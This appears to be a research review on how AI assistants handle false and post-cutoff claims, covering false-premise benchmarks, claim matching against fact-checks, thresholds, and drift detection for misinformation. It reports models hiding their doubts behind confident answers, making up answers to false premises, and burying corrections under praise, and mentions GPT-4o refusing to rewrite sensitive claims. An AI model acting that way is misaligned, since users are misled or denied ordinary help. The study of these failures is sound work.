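Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but part of that gain can come from a model doubting claims more, whether or not they are true. In Qwen 3 8B, a small model, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 71.6% to 73.2% on false claims and from 70.4% to 82.8% on true ones. Improvement on both is better evidence that a model has become better at telling true claims from false ones.

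The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning. It then usually made small errors while gathering supporting evidence, built on those errors, and gave a confident answer, so the user never saw the doubt. Reasoning also made neutral answers rarer. Fewer neutral answers are useful when the facts are settled and the model knows them, but a neutral answer is often the right response to a post-cutoff claim.

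Small models vary widely in how often they make up answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 such questions, including some about things that don't exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them, while three comparable models did so for about 26%, 13% and 7%. The on-device model also refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it was rarely cautious with either kind of question.

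Questions about nonexistent things resemble post-cutoff questions, because a model's weights hold no information about a made-up product or one that went on sale last month.

Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, handled 80% of false premises honestly in the company's own test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, reports 76% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also has an early training cutoff, so people who use cheaper assistants may get ones that have older knowledge and are also worse at resisting false premises.

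Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on another test, MASK, which measures whether pressure can make a model assert things it believes are false. The two tests use different questions, so their scores can't be compared precisely, but the 15-point difference fits the EchoMist finding that a model can be reluctant to state a falsehood and still answer a question that assumes one.

Anthropic has released stronger models since then, including Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Older models' scores are a poor guide to how these perform. Developers' own figures are also hard to compare across companies. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

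### Corrections that users miss

A benchmark counts an answer as a success if it contains a correction, but a correction only helps users who notice and believe it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined this with false statements from translated exam questions, so the models probably knew many of the facts. It covered five languages and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers about it. Most of the models objected less often to the student's and professor's requests than to the direct questions, the same gap that EchoMist found in older models. They also objected less when the user said the statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend.

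The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors. Usually, fewer than half of these answers said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest only hinted at this, such as by calling the statement an oversimplification. Of all answers to students and professors, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The praise or agreement tended to come first. The answers averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines were pushback.

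The researchers then showed four kinds of model answers to 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of false statements from 1 to 5, before and after reading an answer. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after an indirect objection.

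Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, fell significantly only after answers that began with agreement and then objected indirectly. With three languages and four kinds of answer, each group had about 25 people on average, so this result could easily be chance. The statements were also technical, and most participants had no stake in them. People may react differently to a correction of a rumor that frightens or angers them.

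The models objected more often when the researchers started each answer with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue from there. In English, some models then objected as often as they did when asked directly. Some of the increase came from objections to true statements, so this remedy too can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

Indirect wording is a particular problem for post-cutoff claims. An assistant without search can't honestly say that a new rumor is false, so it has to express uncertainty. EchoMist gives such an answer a 3, but if the uncertainty is only a mild qualifier in the middle of a long reply, the user may well go on believing the rumor. The study didn't test statements of ignorance, but its results suggest that an assistant should put them first and word them plainly, for example by saying "I can't confirm that the bridge has closed" before offering any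 possible reasons for a closure.

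## Matching a new claim to an existing fact-check

If a fact-checker has already investigated a new rumor, an assistant that finds the right article can report the result instead of saying that it can't confirm anything. Fact-checkers also need to find existing articles, to avoid investigating a claim twice. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, divides fact-checkers' work into nine stages, from monitoring public debate to acting on the findings. Matching a claim to existing fact-checks is the third stage, before gathering evidence.

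### From a post to a verdict

Suppose someone posts "CHECK YOUR CUPBOARDS!! Hartley's just pulled all its baby formula", where Hartley's is an invented supermarket chain. A matching system can handle the post in seven steps:

1. Spot a checkable claim. "Check your cupboards" is advice, but whether Hartley's withdrew its formula is a question of fact.
2. Restate the claim so that it stands alone, for example as "The supermarket chain Hartley's withdrew all its baby formula in early March 2026." The word "just" would mean nothing to someone who read the post months later.
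3. Embed the claim. An embedding model turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Retrieve candidates. The system compares this vector with the stored vectors of all the fact-checks in its database and keeps the closest ones, often 50.
5. Rerank the candidates. A slower model reads the claim together with each candidate and puts the list in a better order.
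6. Drop fact-checks that don't settle the claim. A language model removes, say, one about another chain's formula.
7. Return the verdict, with the fact-checker's name and the date.

Software does only part of the second step well. Kekatos and colleagues point out that existing tools can work out what a pronoun like "it" refers to, but don't identify the period, population or measure needed to check a claim. The period is especially important for post-cutoff claims, because a sentence that is false in March can be true by June.

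The usual measure of closeness in the fourth step is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system can compute the vectors of all its fact-checks in advance, so searching hundreds of thousands of them is quick. The reranker has to read each pair afresh, so it sees only the short list. An older method, BM25, skips vectors and scores the words that two texts share, giving rare words more weight.

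*A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline much like this one, but without a separate reranker. Across 20 languages, its best embedding model placed a correct fact-check among the top ten for 84% of posts on average, compared with 62% for BM25. The researchers then retrieved 50 fact-checks for each of 1,000 posts in ten languages and used language models to filter the results. Mistral Large removed 90.2% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also 15.4% of the relevant ones. If one of the 50 candidates is relevant, about five irrelevant ones remain after filtering (49 × 0.098). A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, removed slightly more of the irrelevant fact-checks (93.2%) but also removed 43.9% of the relevant ones.

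Some of the remaining five may in fact be relevant. The posts come from MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts linked to fact-checks. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports that many valid links are missing from it.

Embeddings handle dates badly. When Vykopal and colleagues used the embedding model itself to select fact-checks from a given period, its results overlapped by only 2% with those of an ordinary date filter. The test was somewhat unfair, because the instructions named a range of dates while each fact-check carried a single date. Still, it seems safer to store the date separately and filter by it with ordinary software.

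### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers often score matching systems by mean average precision at k, or MAP@k, which rewards a system for placing relevant fact-checks near the top of its first k results. For one claim with R relevant fact-checks in the database,

AP@k = (1 / min(R, k)) × Σ P(i) × rel(i), summed over i = 1 to k.

Here rel(i) is 1 if the result in position i is relevant and 0 otherwise, and P(i) is the share of the first i results that are relevant. MAP@k is the mean of AP@k over all claims. The table shows the calculation for three claims with k = 5.

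| Claim | Positions of the relevant fact-checks | AP@5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| B | 2 and 4 | (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5 |
| C | 7 | 0 |

MAP@5 is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. With k = 10, claim C would contribute 1/7 and the mean would rise to 0.55.

A simpler measure, success@10, is the share of claims with at least one relevant fact-check in the top ten results. All three claims have one, so success@10 is 100%. The measure suits a fact-checker who can scan ten results, but an assistant has to decide which of them, if any, to base its answer on.

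### What counts as a match

*Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) defines two claims as matching if the same evidence or fact-check can verify both. Matching in this sense is different from having similar meanings.

A single fact-check can settle two claims that contradict each other, such as "The city closed the Mill Street bridge" and "The city did not close the Mill Street bridge." Language models can miss this. In one pair that Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga describe, one claim was that the sitcom *Friends* would stay on Netflix through 2019, and the other was that Netflix would drop it after 2018. The human labelers counted the pair as a match, but two models rejected it because the claims conflict.

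A system also can't copy a fact-check's verdict when the new claim negates the one that was checked. If the fact-check rated "The city closed the bridge" false, then "The city did not close the bridge" is true, and an assistant that labeled it false would deny a fact even though it had found the right fact-check.

Swapping a name can have the opposite effect. "The city closed the Hill Street bridge" differs from the Mill Street claim by one letter, but the Mill Street fact-check doesn't settle it. The stories that Covid-19 leaked from Wuhan, from Winnipeg and from Fort Detrick are also separate claims. Other swaps preserve the match, such as replacing a politician's name with a nickname. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) treats changing "According to a Harvard study" to "According to an Oxford study" as another such swap. That is right if the fact-check refuted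 the supposed finding, but wrong if it established only that Harvard had published no such study.

Whether two claims match therefore depends on what the fact-check established as well as their wording. Kekatos and colleagues note that matching is routinely automated, yet nobody has stated when an output is correct.

High scores on matching tests can hide this difficulty. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tested models on 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs, and their best combination of model and prompt classified 96.9% correctly. Another prompt asked whether two statements described "the same event, topic, or idea", and models using it got 94% to 95% right. The two bridge closures share a topic, so a model given that prompt could easily call them a match. The high scores with that prompt suggest that few of the non-matching pairs shared a topic.

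### Edits that hide a match

Magomere and colleagues tested whether matching systems still find the right fact-check after someone edits a claim. They had GPT-4o write edited versions of tweets with known fact-checks. GPT-4o then checked each version and discarded any that the fact-check no longer covered or that no social media user would plausibly write. In a human review, every version that passed this check was valid, though the check threw out over 40% of the valid ones.

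The edits were of six kinds, most of them in a mild and a heavy form:

- Casing: restoring normal capitals, or putting the whole claim in capitals.
- Typos: misspellings, abbreviations and slang.
- Negation: adding one negation or two.
- Entity replacement: changing one name or all of them.
- Rewriting by a language model, with few changes or many.
- Dialect: African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois.

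The team ran 12 retrieval models on two datasets. In CheckThat22, from the 2022 edition of a fact-checking contest called CheckThat!, the models match tweets to 14,231 short verified claims. In FactCheckTweet, they match tweets to 59,951 full articles. The table shows the percentage-point change in MAP@20 on CheckThat22 for five of the models, before any reranking. It uses the heavy form of every edit except negation, for which it uses a single negation.

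| Model | Capitals | Typos | Negation | All names replaced | Rewrite | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0 | −15.0 | +0.5 | −12.4 | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −35.4 | −13.9 | +1.8 | −5.4 | +5.3 | −6.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.0 | −8.4 | +0.2 | −9.8 | +1.8 | −8.5 |
| sentence-t5-large | −9.9 | −5.4 | −27.2 | −5.4 | +1.7 | −3.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

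The two largest drops were in all-distilroberta-v1 and sentence-t5-large. All-distilroberta-v1 treats "apple" and "Apple" as different words, which a system can fix by standardizing capitals before the search. Sentence-t5-large's 27.2-point drop probably comes from its training, which used contradictory sentences as examples of pairs to keep apart. That makes sense for a model that measures similarity of meaning, but it hurts claim matching.

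Rewriting claims with a language model did little harm to matching on CheckThat22 and often improved it, perhaps because the rewritten claims were cleaner. This is mildly reassuring, since AI rewording could put many more variants of a claim into circulation. On FactCheckTweet, however, heavy rewriting lowered the score of all-mpnet-base-v2 by 9.2 points.

NV-Embed-v2, built from a seven-billion-parameter language model, lost at most 2.4 points to any edit on CheckThat22, but it lost 13 points on FactCheckTweet when every name changed. A larger model therefore fixes most of the problems with spelling, capitalization and dialect, but not all of those with names.

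A reranker can't fully repair these losses, because it only reorders the first stage's top 50 candidates and can't recover a fact-check ranked below them. With a strong reranker, sentence-t5-large's loss from a single negation shrank from 27.2 points to 18.5. The reranker can also introduce errors. NV-Embed-v2 lost 0.5 points to a negation before reranking and 7.6 after it.

Magomere and colleagues then tried three ways to make a small embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, more robust:

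- Fine-tuning trained it further on claims paired with their fact-checks.
- Knowledge distillation trained it to give an edited claim nearly the same vector as the original.
- Claim normalization left the model alone and had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search, much like the second step of the pipeline.

The researchers report improvements of up to 17 points on CheckThat22, though their detailed results include larger gains. For claims in Nigerian Pidgin, combining all three methods raised MAP@20 from 0.65 to 0.87. Normalization failed on two claims, which GPT-4o refused to rewrite because they contained sensitive political or religious statements.

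A further test is closer to the situation of an assistant facing post-cutoff claims. It used 721 claims from Meedan, a nonprofit that supports fact-checkers who run tip lines on WhatsApp and other platforms. The claims came from a different period and covered different topics. Fine-tuning plus normalization raised the small model's MAP@20 from 0.53 to 0.62. NV-Embed-v2 with normalization scored highest at 0.65, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 on edited CheckThat22 claims. It put a correct fact-check first for about 56% of the Meedan claims.

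The drop is striking because there were only 1,261 fact-checks to search. Novelty may not fully explain it, since the Meedan claims were also much longer, averaging 150 words compared with 42.

### From a question to an answer

An assistant usually receives a question rather than a post. If a user asks "Which batches of Hartley's formula do I need to return?", the assistant has to state the question's premise, that Hartley's recalled some of its formula, before it can look for a matching fact-check. The EchoMist results suggest that models often fail at this step.

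Having a model fact-check every premise leads it to reject true premises that it can't prove, as described earlier. Matching can avoid this because the system can leave a premise alone when it finds no match. Most true claims and most new false ones have no fact-check, so the lack of one is not evidence either way. When there is no match, the assistant should say that it found no fact-check, or search for other evidence, without treating the premise as false.

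A matching fact-check helps a good deal. Vykopal and colleagues asked models to label their 1,000 posts as true, false or unverifiable. Without fact-checks, Mistral Large scored 26.5 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives each label equal weight, even though 880 of the posts were false. With the retrieved fact-checks and summaries of them, it scored 63.1. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 30.3 to 52.6. Newer models would probably do better, but these scores show that finding fact-checks doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

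Verdicts are also hard to convert between fact-checkers because they use different rating scales. Kekatos and colleagues found no agreed way to convert one scale into another. One scale has six points, while another has five and ends in "uncheckable". An assistant can avoid forcing a verdict such as "mostly false" into a yes or no by reporting what the fact-checker found and why.

A fact-check has to repeat the false claim, so a badly chosen extract can read as support for it. *Google search is vandalising the internet*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a small survey of how the charity's recent articles appeared in Google's results. In 10% to 15% of searches, the displayed text suggested the opposite of the article's conclusion.

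To answer the Hartley's question well, an assistant would first say that a named fact-checker found, on a given date in March, that the chain had recalled no formula. The assistant could then link to the article and tell the user where to look up official recalls. Including the date lets the user judge whether the finding may be out of date.

### Where to set the threshold

A search will nearly always find a closest fact-check, even for a claim that nobody has investigated, so a system needs a threshold for how similar a match must be. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe a tool that journalists and fact-checkers already use as part of a browser extension with over 140,000 users. One of its services compares the first 100 characters of a text with a database of debunked claims and shows matches that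 score above 40, with links to the original debunks.

Its developers chose to compare only the first 100 characters to avoid distant matches. But people who pass on a message often add their own words at the start, as the Facebook copying data showed. A second service compares more of the text, so it may catch some variants that the first one misses.

Suppose a fact-checker has established that the city did not close the Mill Street bridge on Monday, and two users ask questions. The similarity scores here are invented.

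| Question | What happened | Similarity to the fact-checked claim |
|---|---|---|
| "is mill st shut or what, bus went the long way" | The Mill Street bridge is open | 0.74 |
| "Why did the city close the Hill Street bridge on Monday?" | The Hill Street bridge really did close | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the system gets both questions wrong. It finds no match for the first question, which is a variant of the false rumor. An assistant that then answers from its weights may make a false acceptance, treating the closure as real and inventing a reason for it. The system matches the second question to the Mill Street debunk, so the assistant tells the user that a closed bridge is open. This false denial may be unusually convincing because it comes with a citation.

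Lowering the threshold to 0.70 fixes the first error but not the second. Raising it to 0.96 prevents the second, but the system would then miss the first question and most other variants. No threshold fixes both errors, because the true claim scores higher than the variant of the false one. The filter in step six is needed to tell the two apart by comparing names, places and dates.

The best threshold also depends on what share of questions have a matching fact-check. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 questions about new claims have one, roughly in line with the earlier estimate for fact-checked claims. A loose threshold might find 90 of these matches but attach a wrong fact-check to 5% of the other 900 questions, or 45. A third of the answers that cite a fact-check would then cite the wrong one. A strict threshold might find only 70 matches but attach a wrong fact-check to just 1% of the other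 900 questions, or nine, which would reduce the share of wrong citations to 11%.

Missing a match does less harm if the assistant then admits that it doesn't know or searches for other evidence. An assistant that does this can therefore use a stricter matching threshold than one that tends to accept the premises of a question.

### Claims with no usable fact-check

Matching can't help with a rumor until someone has checked it, and by then many people have already seen it. It can still help people who ask later, or who ask about a rumor that has returned or spread from another language. Measuring how much assistants improve after a fact-check appears requires repeated testing over time.

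A published verdict can also stop being true. If the city closes the Mill Street bridge in June, an assistant that relies on the March fact-check will wrongly deny the closure, even though the fact-check was right when published and matches the new question almost word for word. Fact-checkers also revise verdicts when new evidence appears. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to correct a published verdict. Fact-checkers make these corrections by hand, so an assistant that uses an old copy of a database may repeat a verdict that its publisher has withdrawn. Before answering, the assistant should open the current article and check that it covers the period the user is asking about.

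Coverage also varies widely between languages. In SemEval-2025 Task 7, a contest run by Peng and colleagues, 31 teams submitted systems that matched social media posts to fact-checks. In one track the post and fact-check were in the same language, and in the other they could be in different languages. The best system reached a success@10 of 96% on the same-language track, averaged over ten languages, and 86% on the cross-language track. BM25 run on English translations reached 81% and 60%.

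The organizers concluded that systems did worse in Turkish and Polish, which were absent from the training data, though the winning system did better in Turkish than in English. The size of the database seems to matter too. The winning system scored 99.5% in Thai, with 583 fact-checks to search, and 91.6% in English, with 145,287. The high Thai score therefore partly reflects how few fact-checks exist in Thai, which makes the search easier but leaves more rumors without a match.

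These results overstate how well an assistant would do. Every post in the contest had at least one matching fact-check, and the scoring didn't penalize systems for returning irrelevant ones alongside it, so the contest didn't measure how often a system attaches a fact-check to a claim that no one has checked. The cross-language results also depend heavily on English, since 2,337 of the 5,322 test pairs linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check. About 15% of the links in the original MultiClaim data depend on an image or video, so a system that reads only text can't find them.

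Several of the best systems used an embedding model trained to separate the right fact-check from "hard negatives", which are wrong fact-checks that closely resemble it. This may help with near misses such as Hill Street and Mill Street, depending on the examples used in training. Claims about a different bridge would make good hard negatives, but contradictions make bad ones, as sentence-t5-large's results showed.

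### The supply of fact-checks in 2026

Matching systems depend on fact-checks that software can find and read. Many fact-checkers add code called ClaimReview to their articles so that search engines can recognize them as fact-checks. Poynter (2025), an American journalism nonprofit, counted more than 250,000 articles with this code. Google announced in 2025 that it would stop using ClaimReview to highlight fact-checks in its search results, which gives fact-checkers less reason to add the code. But the data still exists, other companies can use the code, and Full Fact still adds it. According to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, Google is also keeping Fact Check Explorer, its search tool for fact-checks.

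Few AI companies pay for fact-checks, though assistants can read most of them. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organizations and found that only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company. Most (62.8%) said they didn't block AI companies' software from copying their sites, while 14.6% said they did.

The number of active fact-checking projects has fallen only slightly so far. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. They work in 116 countries and 70 languages. Ten projects opened in 2025, while more than 30 stopped publishing. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact checkers report challenges* describes the losses as incremental and the count as still above the 419 recorded in 2020.

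The number of projects is a poor measure of how much they publish. The International Fact-Checking Network found that 38.3% of organizations cut staff in 2025 and that 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The share covering public health fell from 95.6% to 86.1%, and the share covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%. But 60.6% now publish in more than one language, up from 52.5%.

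Much of the money for fact-checking comes from technology companies that are withdrawing it. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025. Among organizations elsewhere that took part in the program at any point that year, more than a third got over half of their revenue from it. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is testing Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, as a possible replacement for the program in 16 Latin American countries. Meta's oversight board has urged it to keep professional fact-checkers as well. Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that the company is suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end.

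In Australia, AAP FactCheck's contract with Meta expires at the end of 2026 (UTS, 2025). Google has also ended its support for Full Fact, which had received over £1 million the year before from Google and funds it supports. Full Fact had used Google's money to build AI tools for fact-checking (Full Fact, 2025).

These changes could leave matching systems with fewer fact-checks to find and also make the systems harder to train. The MultiClaim researchers matched posts to fact-checks using links in ClaimReview code and the warnings that Facebook and Instagram placed on posts that fact-checkers had flagged. If these links and warnings become rarer, researchers will have fewer reliable examples of how people word the newest claims.

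## Detecting that claims or facts have changed

A fact-check index goes out of date in two ways. People start asking about rumors that no fact-checker has covered, and old verdicts become wrong, as when a city closes a bridge three months after a fact-checker found it open. Operators need to notice both changes before the assistant gives many wrong answers. Statisticians call such changes drift, and some of their methods for detecting it also work for claims.

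### Three kinds of drift

Let X be a claim as a user words it, and Y its correct label, true or false. The probability of meeting a particular claim with a particular label is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(X) describes what people ask about. P(Y | X) is the chance that a claim worded X has the label Y. The overall share of each label, P(Y), is the sum of P(X) × P(Y | X) over all claims.

| What changes | Usual name | Example | Visible without labels? |
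|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) | Covariate shift | A new vaccine arrives and people start asking about it | Yes |
| P(Y) | Label shift | The share of false claims rises before an election | Only indirectly |
| P(Y \| X) | Concept drift | "The Mill Street bridge is closed" becomes true overnight | No |

A change in the mix of topics can change the share of claims that are false. Suppose 20% of health claims and 5% of sports claims are false. If health claims grow from 10% to 50% of all claims, and the rest are about sports, the share of false claims rises from 6.5% to 12.5%, even though no claim has changed its label.

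Concept drift is the hardest to see because the sentences look the same before and after their labels change. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that Covid-19 was made in a laboratory. In April 2020, Facebook treated it as false and removed posts that repeated it. On May 27, 2021, the company reversed this and allowed the posts, changing the claim's label even though the origin of the virus had not changed.

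Sometimes the drift comes from a missing date. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news item about Donald Trump's narrow victory in the Rust Belt, which counts as real in 2016 and fake in 2020. If the item named the election year, its label would not need to change. This is another reason for a matching system to restate each claim with its date. Adding a date doesn't help with the laboratory claim, where people's assessment of the evidence changed.

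### Why labels come late

The surest way to detect a change in P(Y) or P(Y | X) is to compare recent claims with fact-checkers' verdicts, but verdicts take time. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) tested how soon there is enough evidence to settle a claim. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and human reviewers judged whether the evidence published by a given date could settle each one. Three days before the event's headline date, 3,698 claims could not be settled. That number fell to 1,598 on the day itself and 1,489 three days later.

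Most of those last claims could not be settled, because the model had written about a third of the set to be ambiguous. For the rest, evidence nearly always existed by the end of the first day. But these claims were about prominent world events with wide press coverage. A rumor about one supermarket's baby formula may get no coverage until a fact-checker calls the company.

The gap is larger for older claims. Lu and Setiawan looked for evidence that predated each of 2,513 fact-checked claims and found none for 54% of them. They left out pages whose dates they couldn't recover, so the true share of claims without earlier evidence is lower. Even when evidence is available, someone has to pick the claim, investigate it and write up the result. *Yesterday's News*, which introduces a test of misinformation classifiers, observes that misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label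 it at scale.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

An early alarm therefore has to work without labels. According to *From XAI to MLOps* (2024), the Page-Hinkley test can do this by monitoring a model's inputs or outputs. The test is a form of cumulative-sum chart, which Page proposed in 1954 and Hinkley studied further in 1971 (*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, 2025). It adds up small excesses over time, so it can detect a lasting rise that is too small to notice on any one day.

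In the form that *NOMAD* (2025) gives, the test works like this:

1. Take the day's value, x, and subtract the reference mean, μ, and a tolerance, δ.
2. Add the result to a running total, m.
3. Keep track of the lowest total so far, M.
4. Raise an alarm if m − M is greater than a threshold, λ.

The tolerance makes the total sink on ordinary days. Measuring from the lowest total matters because a long quiet period would otherwise push the total far below zero, and a later rise would first have to make up that ground. Quality-control engineers write the same test in one line,

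U(today) = max(0, U(yesterday) + x − μ − δ),

and raise the alarm when U exceeds λ.

Suppose a vaccination helpline runs an assistant whose users keep asking about the same few hundred claims. On a normal day, 4% of the premises in their questions have no match in the helpline's fact-check index. (A general assistant would have a far higher share, because most claims have no fact-check.) The helpline sets the reference mean at 4%, the tolerance at 1 percentage point and the threshold at 10 points. On day 4, a new rumor raises the unmatched share to 10%.

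| Day | Unmatched premises | Change in total | Total (m) | Lowest total (M) | m − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3% | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | +5 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10% | +5 | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| 6 | 10% | +5 | 13 | −2 | 15 (alarm) |

The difference only equals the threshold of 10 on the second day of the rise, so the alarm goes off on the third. Each day, a lasting rise adds its size minus the tolerance to the difference. A rise to 6% would add one point a day and take 11 days to trigger the alarm, while a rise to 5% would never trigger it. A jump to 16% would trigger it on the first day.

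The choice of reference mean affects the delay. *NOMAD* uses the average of all the values so far instead of a fixed number, so the helpline doesn't have to choose one. But the jump then raises that average too. If the three earlier days in the table were the only history, the alarm would come on the fifth day of the rise instead of the third. After a month of steady 4% days, the average would barely move, and the alarm would again come on the third day.

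### What causes false alarms

Chance variation is one cause of false alarms. If the helpline handled only 25 premises a day, one unmatched premise would add 4 percentage points to that day's unmatched rate. Even if nothing had changed and each premise still had a 4% chance of having no match, these settings would produce a false alarm about once a month. With 1,000 premises a day, chance alone would almost never trigger one.

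*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to checking the quality of medical data, lists high variance and a badly chosen tolerance among the test's weaknesses. It also notes that the test monitors only the mean and that the basic version detects only increases. Detecting a fall in the unmatched share would need a second test running in the other direction. For the helpline, such a fall might mean that users had all turned to one old rumor.

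Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and adds fairly little delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold. In the helpline example, the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold, so doubling it to 20 points would move the alarm from the third day of the rise to the fifth. But many of the people likely to believe a false story see it within hours, so two more days is a long time. A helpline with enough traffic could run the test every hour instead.

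A change detector's settings should come from data in which nothing changed. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tuned the Page-Hinkley test on 20 stable recordings, kept separate from the evaluation data, so that it raised no more false alarms than the detector it was compared with. With those settings, the test took longer to notice a change, 572 samples on average compared with 462. The delay somewhat reduced performance in one version of the system, but the two detectors did about equally well when the system kept its older data and re-sorted it after an alarm. The paper concludes that most of the benefit came from how the system adapted after an alarm, not from the choice of detector.

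Other tests compare windows of time. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a stretch of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, it reports a change and drops the older part. The helpline would not have to choose a reference mean, and the window would grow during quiet periods and shrink after a change. But ADWIN has to store a summary of the window, whereas a cumulative-sum test with a fixed reference mean stores only one number. A few new values are also weak evidence, so both methods take time to confirm small changes.

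The unmatched share can rise and set off an alarm without any misinformation. This would happen if the index went offline, an engineer tightened the matching threshold or a health ministry approved a new vaccine. In the last case, people are asking about something new, and the unmatched premises might all be true. The sensible response is to read a sample of the unmatched premises and look for evidence about them. An assistant that became more skeptical whenever the alarm sounded would deny real events just when people were asking about them most.

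The alarm would also miss the later closure of the Mill Street bridge. Questions about the bridge would still match the old fact-check, so the share of unmatched premises would stay the same while the assistant's answers became wrong.

### Classifiers tested on later events

Drift also affects misinformation classifiers, programs trained on labeled examples to sort posts or articles into true and false. Researchers measure the effect by comparing results on two splits of the same data. A random split mixes posts from all periods, so the classifier trains on posts about some of the same events it is tested on. With a chronological split, it trains on earlier posts and is tested on later ones, as in real use.

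Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, found that random splits significantly overestimated the performance of rumor detectors with every dataset and model they tried. Stepanova and Ross (2023) compared random and chronological splits on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts that each pair a short title with an image. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, repeated their experiment. With two labels, the macro F1 score was 0.881 on the random split and 0.820 on the chronological one. With six labels, such as satire and manipulated content, it fell from 0.737 to 0.673. Stepanova and Ross's scores on later posts were lower, at 0.78 and 0.52, but Guan describes the gap between the splits as similar in size.

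Performance fell most on the rarer labels. When every post counted equally, regardless of its label, the drops were only 3.3 and 1.9 percentage points. Guan also trained a separate classifier on each of 35 consecutive 60-day periods and tested it on all the others. Classifiers did worse when the mix of labels differed more between the training and test periods, with a correlation of −0.878 across groups of periods. One label, imposter content, was absent for roughly the first two years, so classifiers trained on those periods couldn't learn to recognize it.

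Much of the loss on Fakeddit therefore seems to come from a change in the mix of labels, P(Y), and may be weak evidence about whether new falsehoods are harder to recognize than old ones. The correlation was much weaker (−0.407) in Yelp reviews, where the mix of star ratings was more stable. In both datasets, periods also differed in ways that the mix of labels didn't explain.

Wang and colleagues tried to predict the drift instead of only measuring it. Their system, MISDER, first trains an ordinary classifier on news from all the training years. It then learns a small block of numbers for each period that adjusts the classifier to that period, leaving the rest unchanged. A second model learns how these blocks changed over time and forecasts the block for the next period.

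The researchers trained the system on news up to 2017 and tested it on news from 2018. The best version improved slightly on a standard BERT classifier, raising macro F1 from 75.5 to 76.8 on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and from 78.3 to 80.0 on celebrity news from GossipCop. Wang and colleagues didn't include a random split, so it is unclear how much of the loss from drift the system recovered. Forecasts can also only continue trends, so they can't anticipate rumors about unexpected events.

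Recent training data helped modestly. Dropping the newest half of the GossipCop training data lowered the best version's score from 80.0 to 78.7, though some of that drop may be due to having less data rather than older data. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) separates the effects of data age and quantity more carefully in a month-by-month test on false claims by Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. One set of classifiers trained on a moving six-month window and another on a window that kept growing. One of the two models tested did about equally well with both windows, while the other was less consistent.

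### When the model already knows the ending

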